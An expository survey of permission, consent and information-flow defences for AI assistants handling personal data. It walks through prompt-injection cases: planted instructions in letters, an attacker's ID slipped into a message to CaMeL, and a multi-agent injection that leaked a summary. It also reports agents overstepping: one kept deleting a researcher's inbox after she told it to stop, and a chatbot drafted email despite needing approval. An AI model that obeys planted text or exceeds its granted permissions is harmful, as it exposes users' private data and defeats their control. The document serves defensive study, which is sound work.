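Even with well-designed scopes, somebody has to choose among them. In Google Calendar, an app can obtain permission for 24 of the 37 operations through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy, so the right choice is not always obvious. MiniScope computes it. From the services' public documentation it works out which operations each scope permits. The agent then submits its plan as a list of tool calls, and MiniScope solves this problem:

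```
choose x(s) = 1 to grant scope s, or x(s) = 0 to withhold it

minimise      the sum of cost(s) · x(s) over all scopes s
subject to    for every planned call, at least one granted
              scope permits it
```

Zhu and colleagues weight each scope by the number of operations it permits. Suppose a viewing scope permits four operations and an editing scope permits six, and the only operation they share is reading an event. To move an appointment, the assistant must read the event and then change it. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would grant both scopes, with a combined weight of ten, and give the assistant nine different operations. The editing scope covers both calls with a weight of six, so MiniScope grants only that scope.

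If the plan needs scopes that the user has not granted, MiniScope asks the user to approve them. It keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. MiniScope checks each call the agent makes against the granted scopes and forwards permitted calls to the service with the real credentials. This makes MiniScope a protected subsystem in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

To test MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Some requests needed one operation and others several, sometimes across three applications. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. When language models chose the scopes instead, commercial models matched MiniScope's choices in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. Newer models would probably do better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier, but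 a model also has to process long descriptions of every scope. Processing them cost about six cents per request in the tasks that spanned several applications.

The study did not measure attack success or task completion. "Smallest" also means smallest by MiniScope's own measure, which by default weighs deleting a calendar no more heavily than reading its time zone, though developers can set other weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best set is unique. The main limitation is that the guarantee applies only at the level of scopes, so once the assistant has the editing scope, MiniScope lets it move any event.

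### Rules that test the arguments

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, can tell one event from another because its rules test the arguments. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and lists conditions. For the cardiology task, the rules might be:

```
allow   search_mail    when sender = the clinic's address
allow   change_event   when event_id = the cardiology entry
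forbid  send_email     always
```

Progent checks the "forbid" rules for a tool before the "allow" rules and refuses any call that no rule covers. By default, it sends the reason for a refusal back to the model, which can then continue the task in another way.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical. A developer can list a phone app's permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's needs become known only when the user states the task, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Progent therefore has a language model write the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. The model may propose new rules based on the results of later tool calls.

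That second stage is risky, since the results may contain an injection. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true at once, to compare the old and new rules. If *A(P)* is the set of all tool calls that the rules *P* allow, then:

```
if A(new) ⊆ A(old):   apply the new rules automatically
otherwise:            require approval
```

The system automatically accepts changes that narrow a permission, such as letting the agent move only the cardiology entry instead of any event. Adding a permission, such as sending email, requires approval. A deceptive line in the clinic's letter might cause the model that writes the rules to write a bad one, but it can't add a permission without that approval.

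Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of attacks, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules. AgentDojo sets tasks in banking, travel, team messaging and office work, and plants instructions in the material that the agent reads. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded there from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten further settings, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent. The AgentDojo result is more impressive because the test setup automatically approved every proposal to widen what the rules allowed, as a careless user might. Only 6% of updates widened the rules, and when a person reviewed those updates and the initial rules, no attack succeeded.

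A stronger agent resists more attacks by itself, so Progent's rules have fewer left to block. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel, because such attacks need no extra permission. They don't report how much time Progent adds.

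### Fixed labels on tools

In *mandatory access control*, an agent can't loosen the rules by reinterpreting its task, because the rules depend on labels that someone has assigned beforehand. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply the idea in a system called SEAgent. Each tool has five labels:

- whether it acts on something local, external or physical
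- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its results come from a trusted source
- whether those results are personal

While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to which others. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One of its rules blocks any write of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered material from an external tool reached the agent earlier in the same round.

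This rule could stop the cardiology task. If the developer labels mail search as external and unfiltered, and calendar editing as moderately sensitive, the rule forbids reading the clinic's letter and then moving the appointment. The developer would have to write an exception for the clinic or have SEAgent ask the user instead.

No attack from AgentDojo or an extended version of InjecAgent, another collection of attacks, succeeded against SEAgent in the tests. Without protection, 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people then corrected. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on different tasks, so their results do not show how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the rules would have blocked.

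Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's usefulness on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools. In a version that puts each task into a single request, SEAgent got 74.7% of tool calls right in one-tool tasks, against 70.3% for an unprotected agent. It did worse than the unprotected agent in two-tool tasks, with 71.3% against 79.3%, but better in longer ones. It raised only two false alarms, both when the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would end these alarms but would also let text that anyone can add to an article influence a health record.

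A separate part of SEAgent, which selects what the agent remembers between rounds, had a larger effect. With it switched on, correctness in two-tool tasks was 50.0%, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent.

| System | If no rule covers a call | Successful attacks | Useful work | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Refuse, or ask for a new scope | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6% more running time |
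| Progent | Refuse | AgentDojo: 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same as without it | No figure given |
| SEAgent | Allow | AgentDojo: 39.1% → 0% | API-Bank: 68–75% correct, against 63–79% without it | 3–6 ms for rule checks |

The two AgentDojo results do not show that SEAgent is safer, because Progent's came from rules that a model wrote afresh for each task, whereas Ji and colleagues wrote SEAgent's rules with these kinds of attack in mind. For personal records, the difference in the second column matters more. If a developer adds a tool for sharing health data and forgets to write a rule for it, Progent blocks the tool, so somebody notices. SEAgent lets it run unless one of the general rules applies. A developer could combine the two approaches, using fixed labels for what must never happen and task rules for everything else. Progent already supports permanent rules that task rules can't override.

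### The confused deputy

All these checks can still fail if the runtime checks the rights of the wrong party. A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own broad rights to do something for someone who isn't entitled to have it done.

In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts using Meta's support assistant, which was part of a system that could help people back into locked accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior official of the US Space Force. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that it discovered the flaw on 31 May. According to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (Whittaker, 2026), the attacks had begun around 17 April, and Meta notified at least 20,225 people.

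Meta, quoted by Whittaker, attributes the chatbot incident to a fault in ordinary software. The system did not check that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account, and it sent the password reset link to the new address. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares such bots to human support staff whom attackers can talk into granting access. A more suspicious model might have turned some attackers away, but code that compared the two addresses would have refused every request of this kind, however persuasive the conversation. Meta disabled the chatbot and removed the code path that let it reset accounts.

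A strict comparison can also lock out people who need account recovery because they have lost their old email address. They need another way to prove who they are. The attackers said their method failed on accounts with a second login step, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

The cardiology assistant is in a similar position whenever it reads mail, because it has the user's rights over the calendar and the people who write to the user do not. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider uses text to make the agent act with the user's authority. The runtime should therefore check the rights of whoever caused the call as well as those of the agent. This is easy when the clinic's booking program contacts the assistant, because the runtime can identify the program and look up its permissions. It is harder when the user has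 asked the assistant to follow a letter, because both the user and the letter's author contributed to the call.

In a system with several agents, an agent that lacks a permission can get another agent to use it on its behalf. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a search agent from an unverified source had no access to the front door, but it messaged an agent that did, and that agent unlocked the door. SEAgent blocks such a call because it traces the request through its graph back to the unverified agent. The evidence for this defence is a worked example rather than a large test.

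### Where permission checks fail

Some rules are too broad. Ji and colleagues illustrate checks on web addresses with a pattern that accepts any address containing a particular string. An attacker's address passes if it contains the same string, so a rule meant for the clinic's website should compare the exact domain. Users can also widen the rules. When SEAgent prompts the user about a suspicious path, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent exception that overrides the other rules.

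Other rules are precise but come from a misread request. If the user says "Clear Thursday for it" and the model that writes the rules takes this to mean deleting the day's other entries, the runtime will allow exactly those deletions. Follow-up requests make it harder to set the right permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for software projects, and then to summarise the same issue. The new task needs different permissions, but the agent has already read text that an outsider could have written. Clearing everything the agent has read and working out the permissions again is safe, but the agent loses its place in the work. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its rules. The approval step prevents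 this only if whoever approves the change recognises the problem.

An attacker may also supply one of the values in a tool call, even when the request is clear and the rules are correct. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this against CaMeL, a system that fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before reading any untrusted text. The user asked it to give a daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but the message also contained an attacker's ID, and CaMeL gave the attacker access. A check on the tool and the format of the ID would have allowed this call. Blocking it would have required tracking whose message the ID came from.

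Finally, permitted calls can do harm in combination. The assistant may read the medication list and edit the calendar. If it adds "bisoprolol now 5 mg" to the appointment's description, colleagues who can see the calendar learn about the user's heart condition, even though each call followed its own rule. The pseudocode above happens to prevent this by allowing changes only to the start and end, but many useful tasks need to change the description too. Splitting the work between agents does not remove the danger, because permissions that look harmless separately may still combine across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines this problem. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such accumulated access among the main unsolved problems in the field.

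## How users grant and withdraw permission

The permission checks above apply rules that somebody has already written. A developer can write some of these rules for everyone, but people want different things from the same assistant. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, because the agent can't send the details there. It is too loose for a traveller who never wants to share a passport number, because the agent can still send it to airlines.

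Suppose the cardiology patient wants the assistant to read only mail from the clinic, and only until the appointment on 18 March. The system has to turn this wish into a rule that the enforcement layer can apply, and be able to cancel the rule afterwards.

### From a wish to a stored rule

Current systems use four main methods, and some combine them.

| Method | What the user sees | What the system stores |
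|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices | A menu for mail with "always allow", "ask" and "never" | One setting for each tool or type of data |
| Plain-language rules | A box for typing "read the clinic's mail until 18 March" | A structured rule that a model writes from the sentence |
| Prediction | Often nothing except the original request | Rules inferred from the request, or a history of past choices |
| Approval of each action | A prompt such as "Open this letter from the clinic?" | Nothing, or the answer as a rule for next time |

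Fixed choices are the easiest to enforce because each setting is already a rule, but they are coarse. A menu for mail can't single out the clinic, for example. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) groups permissions by consequence instead of by tool. The user sets one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Enforcing these rules requires sorting every tool into the categories. Yan used a language model for this and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The model's sorting let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and Yan concludes that it is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

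Plain-language rules let the user be more precise. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which the user types a sentence, such as one granting access to July's calendar entries, and a model translates it into a formal permission. The user can correct the permission before it takes effect, which matters because a model might turn "the clinic's mail" into mail from any address containing the word "clinic". If the system later refuses an agent's call, a dashboard shows what access was missing.

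The translation also distinguishes a rule from an instruction. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. No separate code enforced her instruction.

Predicting which permissions a task needs requires the least work from the user, who has no form to fill in. *PAuth* proposes that submitting a task should count as consent only to the operations it requires. The system uses the request to generate a description of the calls each service should expect. It also labels each value in a call with its source, so that the service can check that the value belongs to the task. If the system misinterprets the request, however, the user may have no rule to inspect.

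When users approve each action, they can see the actual letter or recipient before deciding, which a rule written in advance could not have named. However, they have to give their attention to every request.

### What research systems and products offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. They sorted the systems by how a user states a policy, how the system turns that policy into an internal rule, and how it detects violations. Some systems use more than one approach at any of these stages.

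| Stage | Approaches, with the number of systems using each |
|---|---|
| Stating the policy | Plain language (6), fixed choices (5), no way to state one (5), security labels such as "private" and "public" (3), structured rules (2), any program the user writes (1) |
| Deriving the rule | The user's policy as it stands (9), a model's prediction (7), a model's translation (4), translation by ordinary code (2), no derivation (1) |
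| Detecting violations | Ordinary code (12), an AI reviewer (3), the user's decision each time (3), code that a model writes for each request (3), code that a model writes in advance from the policy (1), checks supplied by outside tools (1), none (1) |

Twelve of the systems in this research try to reduce the user's effort, eleven state their rules formally, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically. Of the twelve that try to reduce effort, five also enforce their rules deterministically and two others have formal rules. No system fully achieves all three aims. AC4A and PRUDENTIA come closest, but AC4A does not define its formal rules concretely and relies on outside tools for its checks, while PRUDENTIA asks the user to decide too often.

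Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is technically achievable. But the aims are in tension, because a user who makes little effort leaves much unsaid, and a model usually fills in the rest, sometimes wrongly. None of the 21 systems has a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Agenra has such proofs for its core, but it is not one of the 21.

Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those only between sessions. Another two learn from which actions the user allows or refuses, but the user can't undo what they have learned. Permission given once to access the clinic's mail could then remain in effect long after the appointment.

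Products handled later changes to permissions better than almost everything else. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five products: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which operates a remote browser), and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They connected the chatbots to a new Gmail account and gave the desktop agents a folder. They tried tasks under each setting, then withdrew access and tried again.

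- **ChatGPT's chat mode** asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and offered no way to approve anything in advance.
- **ChatGPT's agent mode** had no permission settings for its remote browser, and used Gmail there without asking.
- **Codex** had an AI reviewer that users could switch on or off, but only for all tools at once.
- **The Claude chatbot** created an email draft without asking, although the setting for drafts was "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic on 2 July.
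- **Claude Cowork** gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session. New sessions started without it, but an old session still had the access if the user reopened it.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an AI reviewer would replace most approval prompts in new sessions of its coding agent for individual and team subscribers. An update on 22 October extended this default to most Claude apps from the following week. Anthropic now advertises automatic approval as the default, whereas Michael and Roesner had found it happening unannounced in the chatbot. The announcement does not mention any change to how users withdraw folder access in Cowork.

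### Why frequent prompts weaken consent

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so that figure by itself doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

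Refusals became much less common as the prompts accumulated. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they risked less than someone whose own mailbox was involved, and Anthropic had a product to justify, but neither fact easily explains the size of the decline.

In Yan's study, 113 people with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering an inbox, a calendar and a trip to the airport. They did better than the testers, though not well. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group had an AI reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories.

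| Group | Participants | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI reviewer | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. These participants reported as much control as the others did.

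In the second group, the AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them, so the protection failed at the human step. Some approvals may have been sensible, since most participants in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. It is harder to explain why over a third of those asked to approve every action let the assistant read private messages nobody had asked it to read.

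Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with its own rules, so assignment was not fully random, and the difference between that group and the AI-reviewer group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that user settings alone are enough protection.

Asking users for permission less often, and about something worth judging, may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, against 3% of single actions. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference at least shows that the same people don't approve everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points in a task to confirming once at the end. The cardiology assistant could read the clinic's letter under a standing rule and then ask once, before changing anything, whether to move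 the appointment from 9 to 18 March and raise bisoprolol from 2.5 mg to 5 mg. The user can check those changes against the letter, which is hard to do with a series of prompts about opening messages and calling tools.

### AI reviewers

If people approve nearly everything, a second model may be a better judge of routine actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a reviewer. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the current project go ahead without review. For other actions, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. A blocked agent can look for a safer way to do the task, but after three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system asks the user.

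The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain a prompt injection. This makes the reviewer harder to deceive but also leaves it without some of the facts. In the cardiology task, such a reviewer would see the user's request to update the list from the letter and a call that sets bisoprolol to 50 mg, but not the letter, which says 5 mg.

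Anthropic has published these error rates:

| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Bad action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Bad action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless refusals but lets more bad actions through. The miss rate for actions that exceed the user's wishes was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. An assistant could misread "sort out my appointments"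 in the same way.

Permissions are much harder to enforce when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority went through, many of them as file edits that the reviewer never sees.

Even so, an imperfect reviewer can catch more dangerous commands than an inattentive person. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

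In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, prompt injections succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Codex's AI reviewer. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, but attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without a reviewer, so auto mode had little room to improve on that. OpenAI has since updated Codex's reviewer.

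All these figures come from coding agents. A programmer can often undo an agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file, but a message that reveals a diagnosis can't be taken back. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems. For personal records, an AI reviewer is better suited to deciding which permitted actions deserve a closer look than to overriding a rule that forbids an action outright.

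### Predicting a user's choices

A system can also learn what a particular user tends to allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant, and excluded two for invalid responses. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a hospital booking service or a bank, choosing to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. Five of the questions included data the task did not need.

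The permission predictor combines a language model that uses the user's own past decisions with a second method, like those that recommend films, that uses the decisions of people with similar preferences. It matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for the predictions in which it was most confident, so a developer could apply those automatically and ask the user about the rest. With no history for the user, accuracy was 66.9%, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%.

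At 85% accuracy, an assistant that needs 20 decisions a week gets about three of them wrong. A more serious problem is that the predictor learns from people's choices, which do not always protect them. Only 3% of participants never shared unnecessary data, and when participants mistakenly believed that data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A perfect predictor would reproduce this over-sharing without the prompt that gave users a chance to reconsider. Participants also chose "always share" more often for health and fitness requests (49%) than for financial ones (22%).

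Developers therefore have to decide how much to ask users and how much to automate. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test system and used it to compare six designs with different amounts of user involvement. Three kinds of simulated user answered the prompts in three scenarios. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and AI help could reduce the mental effort of deciding, but the results also depended on realistic behaviour such as fatigue. No design was best in every case. One Janus assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan warns that such a rule may suit the first case but not a later one.

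Simulated users can show what happens if people tire of prompts, but not how quickly real people tire. Brigham and colleagues give a good example of when asking is worthwhile. Somebody sends a message asking for the details of a family reunion, and only the user may know whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger. Improving the reviewer would not supply that fact, so asking the user about the sender is a better use of their attention than asking them to confirm that the assistant may open a letter it needs.

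### Withdrawing permission

When the appointment is over, the user disconnects the mailbox. An interface can show this as one switch, but the system behind it has several things to do:

1. **Refuse new calls.** The runtime marks the permission as withdrawn, and the enforcement layer refuses every later call that depends on it, including calls from sub-agents and old conversations.
2. **Revoke the token.** The runtime asks the mail service to cancel the access token. It must also cancel any refresh token, a longer-lived credential that an app can exchange for new access tokens.
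3. **Stop scheduled jobs.** A nightly search for letters from the clinic has to end, along with any search already under way.
4. **Delete copies.** These include downloaded messages, search indexes and summaries, as well as memories saved from the mail.
5. **Report the result.** The user learns what the system has deleted, what it has kept and why.

The order matters, because a job still running could make new copies while the runtime deletes the old ones. The first step can also fail unnoticed if two permissions overlap. *AC4A* warns that removing one permission may leave another that covers the same access. For example, a user may withdraw permission for March's calendar entries while an older permission for the whole calendar remains in force. The interface should therefore confirm the removal and show what the agent can still reach.

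In August 2026, early users of a personal assistant called Instinct found that disconnecting it did not remove their data. Claire Vo, founder of an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, but three hours later it summarised her emails. *Incident 1675* in the AI Incident Database records her explanation that the Google connection was off but Instinct had kept copies of her mail for later searches. The last stored email reportedly dated from before the disconnection, which suggests that disconnecting had stopped access to new mail, as intended.

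Testers can distinguish continued access from a retained copy by asking the assistant about one message that arrived before the mailbox was disconnected and another that arrived after. If the assistant can describe the later message, it still has some route to the mailbox. If it can describe only the earlier one, it has kept a copy. Michael and Roesner had the commercial agents repeat a task after withdrawing access, but this method reveals a retained copy only if the task concerns old data.

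According to the privacy website Captain Compliance, the AI assistant Instinct did not comply when a product designer named Peter Yang asked it to erase the data it held from his Gmail account. Yang later said that the team had added a setting for removing data from outside services. A related entry in the AI Incident Database reports that another user, Katie Jacobs Stanton, disconnected her email after the assistant took an action she had not authorised. According to the entry, Instinct's developer, Spear Street Technology, said that it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions.

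A deletion setting removes only the copies that the company is willing and able to delete. Instinct's terms gave the company a broad, perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*. Captain Compliance notes that such products often exclude data obtained through Google's interfaces from training, but that it is less clear whether they exclude data from other sources. If a company has already trained a model on someone's messages, deleting the stored messages does not remove what the model learned from them. Users need to know about this training before they connect a mailbox, because disconnecting it later can't undo the training.

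## Tracking private data after it has been read

Deleting stored copies protects the user after the assistant has finished its work, but during the work the assistant has to read private records and write to other people. Suppose the clinic's letter gives the patient's diagnosis, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and the user asks the assistant to tell their manager that they will be away on Thursday 18 March. The user has allowed it to read the letter and to email the manager. If the letter is in the model's prompt when it writes the email, the model may mention the diagnosis to explain the absence. A permission check would allow this email because both the tool and the recipient are permitted.

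### When a disclosure is proper

An agent's permission to read a letter doesn't settle who else may learn what it says. Under *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its setting. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) lists the factors to consider: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of data, the activity it serves, and the terms on which the sender passes it on, such as a promise of confidentiality. A change to any of these can make the flow improper.

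| Data | Sender | Recipient | Purpose | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Clinic | Patient | Treatment | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Assistant | Pharmacist | Checking a new painkiller | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Assistant | Manager | Explaining a day's absence | No |
| Date of absence | Assistant | Manager | Explaining a day's absence | Yes |

Another patient might want the manager to know, for example to get lighter duties. Code can't work out such norms from the letter, but it can track where each piece of text came from and apply a rule about where it may go.

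### Labels that travel with the data

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. SEAgent's labels described tools, whereas these describe the information itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each item two labels. The secrecy label lists who may read the item, and the trust label records whether it comes from a trusted source. When an agent combines two items, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

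```
readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)
trusted(a + b) = trusted(a) and trusted(b)
```

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Text written by a language model is harder to label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the prompt influenced it. Costa and colleagues therefore give it the combined label of everything in the prompt. Before an email leaves, ordinary code applies two rules:

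```
when the agent calls send_email(recipients, body):

    if any recipient is not in readers(body):     refuse
    if the call or its arguments are untrusted:   refuse
    otherwise:                                    allow
```

In the cardiology task, the labels work out like this:

| Text | Who may read it | Trusted? | May it go to the manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone | Yes | Yes |
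| The clinic's letter | User and clinic | No | No |
| An email written with the letter in the prompt | User and clinic | No | No |
| An email written from the request alone | Anyone | Yes | Yes |

A filter that searches for "atrial fibrillation" would miss a paraphrase such as "the doctors are looking at my heart rhythm". The label stops both, because it depends on what the model had read and not on the words it wrote. For the same reason, it stops "I'll be away on 18 March" if the model wrote that with the letter in its prompt.

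The assistant needs both rules. With only the secrecy rule, a planted instruction could make it send the manager a false resignation, because the message contains nothing secret. The diagnosis could still get out under the trust rule alone if the runtime classed the clinic's letter as trusted, perhaps because the clinic signs its mail. Costa and colleagues explain that a system with only the trust rule treats any release of private data from a trusted context as intentional. That assumption is wrong when the model mentions the diagnosis in a mistaken attempt to help.

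As the first row of the table shows, Costa and colleagues label the user's own messages as public by default. If the user types "move my atrial fibrillation check-up", this label does not stop the system from revealing the diagnosis to the manager, so a personal assistant should have a stricter default.

### Withholding what the task does not need

The email written from the request alone was safe because the model had never seen the letter. AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google designed in 2024, gets a similar effect without labels. It is meant to defend against what they call context hijacking, in which an outsider misleads an agent about the situation so that it shares more of the user's data. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other side announces an alien invasion and asks for the user's age to save the Earth.

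AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first sees the user's task and all of the user's data, but nothing from outsiders, and selects the items the task requires. The second talks to the outsider but has only the selected items, so an outsider who tricks it can't extract anything else. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for more, the user can approve it.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on 20 invented people with 26 facts each, such as age, medicines and religious beliefs, and on eight tasks. These are the results for Gemini Ultra on the more clear-cut cases:

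| Agent | Private facts protected, ordinary questions | Private facts protected, hijacking | Appropriate facts shared, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the data | 94% | 45% | 99% |
| AirGapAgent | 97% | 97% | 89% |

With GPT-4, AirGapAgent protected 87% of private facts under attack, compared with 31% for a single model. Newer models would probably resist such attacks better on their own. AirGapAgent's protections also made it withhold about a tenth of the facts it should have shared. Gemini Ultra's scores may be inflated because it generated the answer key, although people then checked the key.

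AirGapAgent's first model needs a precise description of the task. When it was given only the general area, such as health or scheduling, protection against ordinary questions fell from 97% to 69% on the full set of cases. AirGapAgent also doesn't track data after selecting it. An assistant that needs the clinic's letter to update the medication list could later repeat the diagnosis in an email to the manager, unless the developer treats the email as a separate task with its own data selection.

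### Separating the plan from the text

CaMeL, the system that fixes its sequence of tool calls in advance, does follow data after the agent has read them. It builds on the *dual LLM* pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a planning model sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. As the program runs, ordinary code records which values each result depends on, and can check a policy before each tool call. If the user asks the assistant to tell the manager the new date without saying what it is, the program might be:

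```
letter = search_mail(sender = clinic)
day    = quarantined_model("What is the new date?", letter)
send_email(to = manager, body = "I'll be away on " + day)
```

An instruction hidden in the letter can't add a second email, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the letter. It can still make the quarantined model return a wrong date, or the diagnosis in place of a date. The front-door attack on CaMeL used the same weakness. A secrecy policy would block the email whether it contained the diagnosis or the correct date, because either one comes from a letter that the manager isn't allowed to read.

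Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents with five different models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The tests used no data policies, so the figures measure how well CaMeL protects the plan, but not how well it prevents leaks of private data.

One of their demonstrations shows how the plan can still change when agents work together. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. Somebody had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent handled it as data, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the summary to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions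 and data through separate channels, with the labels attached. No attacks succeeded after that, and the strongest models completed only modestly fewer tasks.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies writing the plans in Python as another weakness, because several features of the language make it hard to analyse in advance where data will go. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

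### Letting the planner decide what to open

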